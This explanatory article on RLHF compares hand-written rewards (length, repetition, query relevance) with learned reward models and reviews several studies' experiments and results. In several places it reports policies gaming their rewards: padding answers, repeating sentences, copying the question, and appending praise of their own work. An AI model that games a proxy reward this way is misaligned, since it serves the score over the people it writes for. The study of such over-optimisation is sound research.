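# What it shows about preference data when simple heuristic rewards match learned reward models

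## What is a learned reward model, and what counts as matching one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on records of which of two answers people preferred, then train a language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it did much to turn raw text predictors into chat assistants.

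*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces RLHF to work on games and robotics in 2017. Researchers then applied it to summarising text, including in an influential 2020 project, and OpenAI extended it to a much broader range of tasks with InstructGPT in 2022. Before RLHF was applied to text, researchers who trained text generators by reinforcement learning often computed the reward with formulas that counted word overlap with a reference text. The generators learned to score well with sentences that were not fluent.

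Several groups have since replaced the network with simple rules based on answer length, relevance to the question, formatting, word overlap or a checklist, and kept much of the benefit. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) summarize this work in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, noting that such replacements often reduce performance very little. A heuristic reward is a fixed, readable rule like these that is not trained on human choices. If a word count can replace a network trained on tens of thousands of human choices, it is fair to ask what information those choices contained.

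### From a preference pair to a score

A learned reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one that an annotator marked as better (chosen) and one marked as worse (rejected). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts.

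The network starts life as a language model. OpenAI's team took one with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer that predicts the next word, and trained what remained to output a single number. Learning that number from choices requires an assumption about how scores and choices relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

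Suppose the network gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, which is the predicted probability that an annotator picks A. If the annotator picks A, the training loss for the pair is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator picks B, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, in proportion to the probability the network gave to the answer the annotator didn't pick (0.31 in the first case, 0.69 in the second). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences.

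The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69, so a raw score means nothing by itself, and OpenAI's team had to set the zero point by hand. The natural measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score.

Reward models predict human preferences less accurately than a newcomer might expect. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. In *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a reward model for web question answering reached only 61.5%, where chance is 50%. A rule therefore needs to beat chance by only a fairly small margin to match a reward model's accuracy.

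### Who chose, and between what

Public preference datasets differ a good deal in who did the choosing and who wrote the answers.

| Dataset | Who chose | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons | Contractors working for OpenAI | Versions of GPT-3 with access to a web browser |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, judging helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in another | Anthropic's own models, in live conversation |
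| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website, voting on their own prompts | Two anonymous models at a time, from many developers |
| PRISM | About 1,400 participants, rating answers in their own conversations | 21 different models |
| Community Alignment | Participants, choosing within their own conversations | One model, four answers per turn |
| Stack | StackExchange users, through upvotes | Other StackExchange users |
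| RLCD | Nobody: the label follows from the instruction behind each answer | A language model, with prompts that steer it towards a good or a bad answer |

Singhal and colleagues used WebGPT (19,600 examples), Stack (100,000 pairs) and RLCD (40,000). RLCD contains no human choices, which limits what we can learn from it about human preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues used 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from an English-only part of Community Alignment. In PRISM, the first answers in a conversation come from different models, so choosing between them is partly choosing between models. Community Alignment avoids this by drawing every answer in a turn from the same model.

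### From a score to a trained policy

Once the reward model is fixed, its role changes from predicting choices to supplying a training signal. The language model in training is called the policy. It usually begins as a copy of a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), meaning training on example answers. The policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximise

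E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_SFT(· | x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer generated by the policy π, and π_SFT is the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy's output distribution from moving away from that of π_SFT. In practice, training subtracts β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) from the reward for each sampled answer.

If an answer scores 1.2 and the policy has become 100 times as likely to write it as the starting model was, the penalty is β times the logarithm of 100, or about 4.6β. With β at 0.04, the standard setting in the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, the penalty is 0.18 and the net score is 1.02. At their stricter setting of 0.12, the net score is only 0.65. The penalty limits over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising during training while true quality stalls or falls.

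Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. PPO makes an answer more likely if its reward is higher than predicted (a positive advantage) and less likely if its reward is lower. It also clips the objective to remove any benefit from changing a word's probability by more than a set ratio in a single update.

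Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper). To get each answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from that answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.0 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so their advantages are about 1.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −1.1. GRPO keeps the clipping and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group.

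In both algorithms, r can be any function that maps a prompt and an answer to a number, and it need not come from a network. GRPO's division also cancels the units of r, so a word count works mechanically as well as a score in log-odds. An experimenter can therefore change r while keeping the prompts, the starting model and the algorithm the same.

### Where preference-trained rewards are still in use

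Rewards no longer come only from human preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two other sources: verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, and rubric rewards, where a language model grades an answer against explicit criteria. Reinforcement learning on such tasks is now a standard stage after pretraining, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes program checks as reliable but limited to outcomes a machine can check, and preference-based reward models as broadly applicable but sometimes opaque.

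So preference-trained rewards have held on where there is no right answer to check, chiefly in conversation. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a well-documented case:

- For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, one that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. The training data included part of a release of 140,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons.
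- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RLHF as a separate stage after the verifiable-reward training, meant to improve instruction following and the overall quality of interaction.
- By October, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company was running both kinds of reward together and sending each sample to the appropriate verifier or reward model. It also trained a specialist chat model mainly by RLHF, with newly collected preference data, and distilled that model's behaviour into the final one.

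For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models and had the policy itself grade answers under rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. This still departs from common practice in RLHF. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes scalar models as the standard interface, but objects that they reduce heterogeneous preferences to a single number.

### Three meanings of a match

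A report that a simple rule "matches" a reward model can rest on any of three tests.

A rule has a **label match** with a reward model when it picks the human-chosen answer in held-out preference pairs about as often as the reward model does. Testing this doesn't require training a policy.

In a **policy match**, a policy trained on the rule performs about as well as one trained on the reward model. Experimenters usually compare the two using an LLM judge, a language model that replaces human raters in deciding which of two answers is better. A policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Singhal and colleagues used a panel of 12 simulated annotators on 500 held-out prompts per task, and cautioned that the panel might itself favour longer answers.

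To test for a **gold match**, experimenters train a policy on the rule and, during training, also score its answers with a stronger "gold" reward model that plays no part in the training. The rule passes if the gold score rises steadily as the rule's own score rises. The gold model is a proxy for human judgement, but it is also a learned network and can have faults that come from its own training data.

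Rewards that match on preference labels do not necessarily train similar policies. In PPO experiments reported in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Yet top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when they were built from a different base model than the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not reliably train stronger language models.

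One reason is that accuracy measures only which answer in a fixed pair scores higher, while a policy learns from its own answers and how much their scores differ. Under the objective above, a rule that ordered every pair correctly by a margin of 0.001 would have perfect accuracy but would barely move the policy against the KL penalty.

Policy match does not imply label match either. Suppose a starting model's only obvious fault is that its answers are too short. A rule that fixes this will produce a much better policy, even if it is useless for choosing between two answers of decent length. Policies with equal win rates can also be quite different. If two policies each beat the starting model on 290 of 500 prompts (58%), they may share as few as 80 of those wins.

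Gold match concerns the whole course of training, while policy match usually compares two finished models. A rule can look as good as the reward model at the checkpoint where the experimenter stopped, but badly degrade the policy a few hundred steps later. The gold score can also rise steadily when training on the rule, but level off well below the score that training on the learned reward would have reached.

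Label accuracy does not predict gold match either, because the pairs in a dataset contain answers of ordinary length and style. "Longer is better" may rank those answers fairly well but do terribly on the 3,000-word answers that a policy produces once it is rewarded only for length. Conversely, a rule that is right about the one feature the policy is changing can raise the gold score even if it misorders many human-labelled pairs.

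For label match, raw accuracies flatter the rule, since guessing already earns 50%. A fairer measure is the share above chance:

share above chance = (rule's accuracy − 0.5) / (reward model's accuracy − 0.5)

Suppose a rule agrees with annotators on 60% of pairs and a reward model agrees with them on 70%. Guessing would agree on 50%, so the rule's share above chance is 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.5, meaning it has half of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Dividing 60% by 70% gives 0.86, which makes the two seem nearly equal. The share above chance can also be calculated for AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, because guessing scores 0.5 there too.

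The measure is more sensitive to small changes in a rule's accuracy when the reward model is weak. One extra percentage point of accuracy moves the rule's share by almost nine points when measured against the 61.5% reward model for WebGPT, but by about three when measured against the 80% that Singhal and colleagues reached on RLCD. A share of 0.5 also doesn't show which pairs the rule gets right, and some of them may be pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

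## How much of the gain from preference training does length alone reproduce?

Answer length is the simplest rule anyone has used in place of a reward model. By 2023 researchers had often noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. To measure how much of the benefit came from the extra length, Singhal and colleagues trained one policy on a learned reward model and another on a reward that only counted tokens (words or pieces of words), then compared both with the SFT model from which they were trained.

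### The length-only reward

All the policies and reward models in the main experiments started from LLaMA-7B, an early Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. The length-only reward for an answer y is

R(y) = 1 − | len(y) / L − 1 |

where len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward peaks at 1 when an answer hits the target and falls off evenly on either side. The SFT model's WebGPT answers averaged 100 tokens. An answer of that length scores 1 − |100/156 − 1|, or 0.64. An answer of 140 tokens scores 0.90, and one of 200 tokens scores 0.72. On WebGPT the policy never met the downward slope in training, because Singhal and colleagues capped training answers at 156 tokens.

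This reward does not depend on the prompt. A string of 156 nonsense tokens would get the maximum reward, and only the KL penalty discourages the policy from writing one.

The table gives each policy's win rate against the SFT model, with average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
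| PPO on length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| PPO on length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |

Length-only PPO gained six points on WebGPT, where the learned reward gained eight, and it gained slightly more than the learned reward on the other two datasets. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.2 points, so these one- and two-point differences mean little, and the experiment couldn't have detected a modest advantage for either reward. PPO generally ran for only 150 to 200 steps. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) examined whether a length reward leads to over-optimisation.

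### Why longer answers are not the whole explanation

On WebGPT and RLCD, longer answers alone do not explain why the length-trained policy wins with simulated annotators. Singhal and colleagues tested this by drawing eight answers per prompt from the SFT model and keeping the longest, without further training. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained policy won 56% with only 118 tokens. On RLCD the longest answers won 52% at 117 tokens, while the length-trained policy won 64% at 98. Training on length must therefore have changed something else about the answers.

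On Stack, picking the longest of eight answers worked about as well as either kind of PPO. One possible reason is that some of the SFT model's short answers barely answered the question. When asked how to detect an unplugged power cord on a Symbian phone, it replied with little more than a list of links. Picking the longest answer would discard most replies like that.

The other control dropped the KL penalty from length-only PPO. The answers got longer, but the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, neither significantly different from 50%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, which the SFT model would rarely write, so the policy lengthens its answers by being more descriptive.

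Length is a plausible explanation for the gain from preference training, but it can't be the full one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by exp(R/β) and then rescales. If the reward R depends only on length, all answers of the same length get the same multiplier. At any given length, the ideal policy would therefore produce the same mix of answers as the SFT model.

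So the better answers came either from a different spread of lengths or from side effects of imperfect training. The spread could matter because the longest of eight samples will often be a rambling outlier, and a policy trained toward a target length isn't rewarded for imitating it. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Dropping the penalty also didn't simply let the policy optimise its reward more fully. On RLCD, the unpenalised policy overshot its 120-token target by 43 tokens. An answer of its average length earns a length reward of 0.64, compared with 0.82 for an answer of the penalised policy's average length.

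### How much of the learned reward came through length

The length-only run shows what a token count can do by itself. Singhal and colleagues also measured how far the policy trained on the learned reward had relied on length, in four steps:

1. Sort the answers of the SFT model and the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bucket, subtract the average reward of the SFT answers from that of the PPO answers.
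3. Average these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it from both models. The result is the non-length reward gain.
4. Divide this by the overall rise in average reward.

Suppose the SFT model and the PPO policy each write 100 answers, grouped into two buckets by length. The SFT model writes 80 short answers that average 0.20 in reward and 20 longer ones that average 0.60, for an overall average of 0.28. The PPO policy writes 20 short answers that average 0.25 and 80 longer ones that average 0.65, for an overall average of 0.57. The overall average rises by 0.29, but the average within each bucket rises by only 0.05. The non-length share of the gain is 0.05 / 0.29, or 17%, and the rest comes from writing more long answers.

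In the real data, the share of the reward gain that length did not explain was 2% on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The WebGPT policy raised its reward by 0.82, and only 0.02 of that came from improvement among answers of similar length. Stack's share was probably higher because its SFT answers already averaged 203 tokens and had little room to grow before the length limit.

The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks, because standard PPO lengthened answers so much on WebGPT and Stack that few buckets held answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers much closer to their original length, and got non-length shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. The non-length share also understates what content contributed, because the method attributes to length any gain that comes with added length. For example,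 an answer that earns more reward because it gives two reasons where the SFT model gave one will usually land in a bucket of longer answers, so the extra reward counts as a length effect.

### How well length predicts the labels

To test length for a label match, the rule is to always pick the longer answer in a pair.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-answer rule | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
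| Learned reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Rule's share above chance | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Picking the longer answer achieves about half of the reward model's advantage over guessing on WebGPT, and a bit less than half on the other two datasets. These shares are rough. The reward models' accuracies come from held-out pairs, but the figures for picking the longer answer come from an analysis of whether the preference data lean towards long answers, which may have used a different split. WebGPT's held-out set also has only about 1,600 pairs, so sampling error could move its share by ten percentage points in either direction.

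Length looks much stronger as a training signal than as a predictor of labels. It accounts for about half of the label signal, but training on length alone recovered at least three quarters of the gain in win rate. It would therefore be badly wrong to infer from the win rates that annotators chose almost entirely by length.

The link with length also depends on what the annotators were asked to judge. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where refusing to answer is often the safe choice. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and training on those scores with PPO did not make answers longer.

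### Is length a legitimate thing to reward?

Singhal and colleagues concede in their introduction that a longer answer may be better because it says more. In one of their WebGPT samples, the SFT model was asked which mixture a magnet would separate and chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO on the learned reward, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why. But in another sample, which asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory, and the PPO policy gave seven sentences, several of them filler.

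*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how closely length and quality can go together. People compared pairs of outputs generated at different levels of quality. The longer output was the one intended to be better in 99.3% of pairs, but people picked the intended better one only 66.9% of the time. Always choosing the longer output would have matched the intended quality far more often than the human judges did. The researchers then regenerated outputs to reverse the length difference and had returning annotators judge the pairs again, but they concluded that even this could not separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance. A longer output may contain more useful analysis, and forcing an output to a given word count can change its quality.

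*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) analyzes the problem using what it calls information mass, measured by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable a text is given its prompt). Answers written under a request for detail beat ordinary answers, which beat answers written under a request for brevity. This fits the view that judges reward information, but the judges were language models, and a request for detail adds words as well as information.

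There is better evidence that some people really want longer answers and others don't. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight than any other feature in participants' ratings of AI answers. Participants who had more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. A one-standard-deviation increase in the balance of such requests lowered the weight by 0.78 rating points per standard deviation of length. This relationship would be odd if people merely mistook length for quality.

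Preferred answers can be longer without being better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between clinical answers against separate grades for safety. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical grades.

Removing the reward for length can also do harm. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by GRPO against a modern reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The answers got shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. They explain that features like length are partly informative about quality and correlated with one another, so penalizing one makes training push harder on the others.

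The argument that annotators can legitimately prefer long answers counters the claim that they were making a mistake, but it is a much weaker defense of the WebGPT reward model. Even if every one of those preferences was sensible, a reward model trained on 18,000 comparisons produced a policy that was hard to distinguish, at least by win rate, from one trained on a token count.

### Does the result hold for stronger models?

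The 2023 result is still the standard reference. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calls it the cleanest precedent for an apparent quality gain that is mostly a gain in length, but notes that the evidence all comes from chat models. No published work appears to have repeated length-only PPO with a current policy and reward model. Researchers have since run the reverse experiment several times, keeping the learned reward but preventing answers from getting longer, to see whether the gain remains.

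In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on Chatbot Arena prompts, using rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the strongest open reward models. To control length, they multiplied each answer's reward by 1 / (1 + α · length / group average length). With α at 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judges answers to difficult user prompts, with average token counts in brackets.

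| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6 (1,139) | 77.2 (1,171) |
| GRPO on the learned reward | 85.8 (2,374) | 90.6 (2,343) |
| The same, with length control | 85.9 (1,377) | 92.8 (1,178) |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the answers, as PPO had done on WebGPT, but this time the extra length wasn't needed. With length control, the 8B model gained 15.6 points while its answers grew by seven tokens. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark with an LLM judge, plain GRPO nearly tripled the length of the 4B model's answers and lowered its score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GRPO with length control raised it to 44.1.

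Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, used a milder length control. They computed advantages from the reward model alone, then gave a small bonus to the shorter answers among those with a positive advantage. Two policies achieved 98% and 102% of the average gain from uncontrolled training while using about a quarter fewer tokens than their starting models. This evidence is weaker than that of Li and colleagues, whose models did not write out their reasoning before answering. Here the token counts include hidden reasoning, so the answers the judge saw may not have shrunk by as much. Both policies also got worse at instruction following, so the whole average gain came from the two benchmarks with an LLM judge.

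Training on a learned reward now sometimes shortens answers even without length control. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a Qwen3-4B model with GRPO against an earlier Skywork reward model shortened its average AlpacaEval answer by 44%, but its raw win rate rose from 69.4% to 72.2%. A different training algorithm shortened answers by 36% and reached a raw win rate of 79.9%.

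Part of the reason is that developers of newer reward models have curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems. In one version the correct answer averaged 171 words, and in the other a language model had padded it to 477. An older model, built on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance on the short version but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a padded right one. A length-only reward would be a poor substitute for such a model, since the two would often reinforce different answers.

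Longer output during RLHF does not prove that the reward favours length. When NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano*, output grew rapidly, but mostly in the reasoning, which was not part of the reward model's input. Length control cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

The finding that reward improvements come mainly from length holds for the reward models and short-answer SFT models of 2023, but probably not for current ones. It is less certain whether a policy trained on length alone would still match one trained on a learned reward, because controlling for length shows only that the learned reward adds something besides length. There is some reason to expect a length-only reward to have a smaller effect now, since the WebGPT model began with 100-token answers and had obvious room to lengthen them, while Qwen3-8B began at nearly 1,200 tokens.

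A large gain on chat benchmarks may depend little on preference data. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a learned reward to train a Qwen3-4B base model, which had not yet been through chat training, on ordinary chat prompts. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 26.5 to 79.4, and was still 77.0 after an adjustment for length and formatting. But a policy trained only on maths problems, with a program checking the final answers, reached 64.2, which is 71% of the gain without any preference data. The share depends heavily on the benchmark, since the maths policy achieved only 45% of the gain on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

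The closest thing to a modern length-reward experiment is in mathematics, where *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the check for a correct answer with a reward for valid formatting and moderate length. Across six models, the final scores were 92% to 107% of those from training on correctness, and the improvements over the starting model were about 78% to 123% as large. Most of the improvement came from formatting, which supplied 91% of it for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before length was added. Xin and colleagues conclude that the training mostly draws out abilities the model already has.

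The mathematics answer key contains far more information than formatting and length, but the policies improved without most of it. The same could be true of human preference labels, so the win rates of length-trained policies are weak evidence about what the labels contain.

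## What has to be added to length before a hand-written reward works?

A reward for length alone can match a learned reward model in a short training run that starts from a weak model. In *Preference-free Alignment Learning with Regularized Relevance Reward*, Kim and Seo (2024) built a rule that keeps working in longer runs. They later reworked the study as *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* and called the method reverse reward engineering. In this method, they added parts to a readable rule until it passed the gold match test against a strong learned reward model.

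The gold model was StarlingRM-34B. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report in its model card, *Starling-RM-34B*, that they trained it on comparisons made by GPT-4, and warn that it probably shares GPT-4's bias toward longer answers and certain formats. On a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, it picks the winner 80.7% of the time. A rule that tracks this model therefore tracks GPT-4's preferences, which agree fairly well with those of human voters.

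### The parts of the rule

Two of the parts depend only on the answer y:

length incentive = words in y / 100

repetition penalty = distinct trigrams in y / all trigrams in y

A trigram is a run of three consecutive words. The penalty is 1 if no trigram occurs twice, and it falls towards 0 as the answer becomes more repetitive.

The third part, query relevance, compares the answer with the question x:

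query relevance = M(x) · M(y)

M is Contriever, a search model with 110 million parameters that turns a text into a vector. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Contriever learned from unlabelled web and Wikipedia text, and its score measures how close two texts are in topic. For the question "Where was Marie Curie born?", it gives 1.05 to a sentence with her date of birth and 1.01 to a sentence about Pierre Curie's birth in Paris, though neither sentence answers the question.

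For open-ended questions, the reward is the product of all three parts. Closed questions have a narrow range of acceptable answers, so Kim and Seo dropped the length incentive there and rewarded similarity to a reference answer:

closed-question reward = F( M(reference) · M(y) ) × repetition penalty

GPT-4 sorted the questions into open-ended ones, such as "How can I make a good first impression?", and closed ones, such as "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?" F stretches the similarity scores to the range of the length incentive, so that both kinds of question give rewards of similar size.

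The open-ended question "How do I keep my plants alive while I'm on holiday?" and two invented answers illustrate what each part does. The first answer is "Water your plants before you leave", written four times. The second is "Soak the soil before you leave and move the pots into shade." The relevance scores in the table are also invented, and the first answer gets the higher one because it reuses the word "plants" from the question.

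| | Repeated sentence | Plain advice |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 24 | 12 |
| Length incentive | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Repetition penalty | 6/22 = 0.27 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Length × repetition | 0.065 | 0.120 |
| Query relevance | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Reward | 0.079 | 0.120 |

Length alone scores the repeated sentence twice as high, and the repetition penalty reverses the order. An answer of n words has n − 2 trigrams, so for all but the shortest answers the first two parts multiply to almost exactly the number of distinct trigrams divided by 100. The length reward becomes a reward for the amount of new text, so a policy gains nothing by repeating itself.

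Relevance is a weaker check on length. The reward multiplies the two, so an off-topic answer with half the relevance gets the same score if it is twice as long.

On a closed question, the open-ended formula would give a higher score to a long essay on the Fast and Furious films than to a sentence that gives the number asked for. The reference-answer formula removes that incentive, although a sentence with the wrong number would also be very close to the reference answer.

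### How well each version tracked the gold model

The revised paper reports the Spearman correlation between the rule's score and the gold score for policies trained on HH-RLHF prompts. This statistic compares rank orders, and it equals 1 if the two scores always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

| Rule used as the reward | Correlation with the gold score |
|---|---|
| Length incentive | −0.66 |
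| Length × repetition | 0.05 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 0.86 |
| Full rule, with closed questions treated separately | 0.99 |

The jump from 0.05 to 0.86 is the best evidence that relevance matters. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gain, so the 0.99 doesn't mean that the rule trains as good a policy as the gold model would.

Scores from a different learned reward model give similar support. In the first version of the study, Kim and Seo scored checkpoints with UltraRM-13B, an open model they had not used in that training run, and its scores rose with the rule's (Pearson correlation of 0.97).

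### Why length alone eventually fails

Training on length alone raised the gold score for about 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then lowered it. The 2023 length-only experiment never went beyond 400 steps. According to the revised paper, the two results differ because the earlier runs ended before over-optimisation began.

This is plausible, but the amount of training in a step varies. The 2023 runs used 64 answers per step, while the settings published with Kim and Seo's first version give 8 to 32. If the later runs kept those settings, their 1,000 steps covered between 8,000 and 32,000 answers, while 400 steps of the 2023 runs covered 25,600. The gap in training between the experiments may be much smaller than the gap in steps.

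Kim and Seo's length reward, words divided by 100, also differs from the 2023 reward in having no target length. They let answers run to 512 or 768 tokens, well above the 2023 caps, so their policies had far more room to produce overlong answers.

But even with a target, the length reward can make a better starting model worse. Kim and Seo applied the 2023 formula to Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 73.7% to 65.7%, and its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point scale for two-turn conversations, fell from 6.1 to 5.8.

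In one sample output showing this failure, a policy trained on the length incentive was asked why turkey became the Thanksgiving food. It gave a reasonable history and then printed the same two sentences about turkeys and Christmas over and over.

Rewarding relevance alone makes answers too short. A policy trained only on Contriever's score won 20% of comparisons with its SFT model, and its answers shrank from 173 tokens to 69. About 40% of them were copies of the question, since few texts are closer to a question in topic. Kim and Seo then multiplied relevance by length, but the policy could still score well by repeating the question, so the rule also needs a repetition penalty.

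Developers who write length rewards by hand have since tended to include an upper limit. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trains models to write very long texts, gives the full reward for any length within a target range and reduces it linearly on either side. It puts the advantages from the length reward, a learned writing reward and a format reward on a common scale so that length can't dominate, then averages them. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) penalizes length instead. The penalty is zero below a minimum length, grows with each token above it, and stays at −1 past a maximum length.

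Learned reward models can produce the same kind of padding. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on creative writing with a conventional scalar reward model, and its responses averaged 1,872 in length. Responses averaged 1,292 from a policy trained with a reward model that writes out comparisons between answers. Training with the scalar reward also led the policy to append explanations and praise of its own work, which averaged 417 in length, compared with 58 for the other policy.

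### Policies trained on the full rule

To compare the rule with open reward models, Kim and Seo fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF's chosen answers and ran PPO from that SFT model on about 21,500 prompts, changing only the reward between runs. GPT-4 judged the answers on all three benchmarks. Vicuna-Bench compares each policy with the SFT model and counts a tie as half a win, while AlpacaEval compares each policy with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

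| Reward | Comparisons used to train the reward | Vicuna-Bench | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 50.0% | 15.9% | 3.9 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 477,000 | 59.4% | 19.6% | 3.8 |
| OpenAssistant | 393,000 | 61.3% | 19.1% | 3.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B reward model | 509,000 | 62.5% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| UltraRM-13B | 256,000 | 73.8% | 28.0% | 4.2 |
| Full rule | 0 | 76.9% | 23.4% | 4.4 |

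The rule beats UltraRM-13B on the two smaller benchmarks and loses on the largest, AlpacaEval. Its 3.1-point lead on Vicuna-Bench, which has 80 questions, amounts to two and a half questions. UltraRM's 4.6-point lead on AlpacaEval, which has 805 questions, is about twice its standard error. On these numbers, the rule and UltraRM are close, but the more precise comparison favors UltraRM.

Kim and Seo suggest that AlpacaEval is the less rigorous test, because it gives the judge no reference answers and doesn't repeat each comparison with the answers in the opposite order. Some of UltraRM's lead may also come from preferences it shares with the judge, GPT-4, because UltraRM's training data included tens of thousands of GPT-4 judgements.

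The LLaMA-2-7B reward model is a better comparison than UltraRM for a question about human preference data, because Kim and Seo trained it on half a million human choices, taken from HH-RLHF and Reddit upvotes, with no AI judgements. The policy trained with the hand-written rule beat the one trained with this reward model on every benchmark, and by 14 points on Vicuna-Bench.

The policy trained on the rule also produced the longest answers, averaging 243 tokens on AlpacaEval, compared with 213 for the policy trained on UltraRM, 146 for the one trained on the LLaMA-2-7B reward model and 126 for the SFT model. Any bias towards longer answers in the judge would therefore have helped the rule.

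### What each part buys

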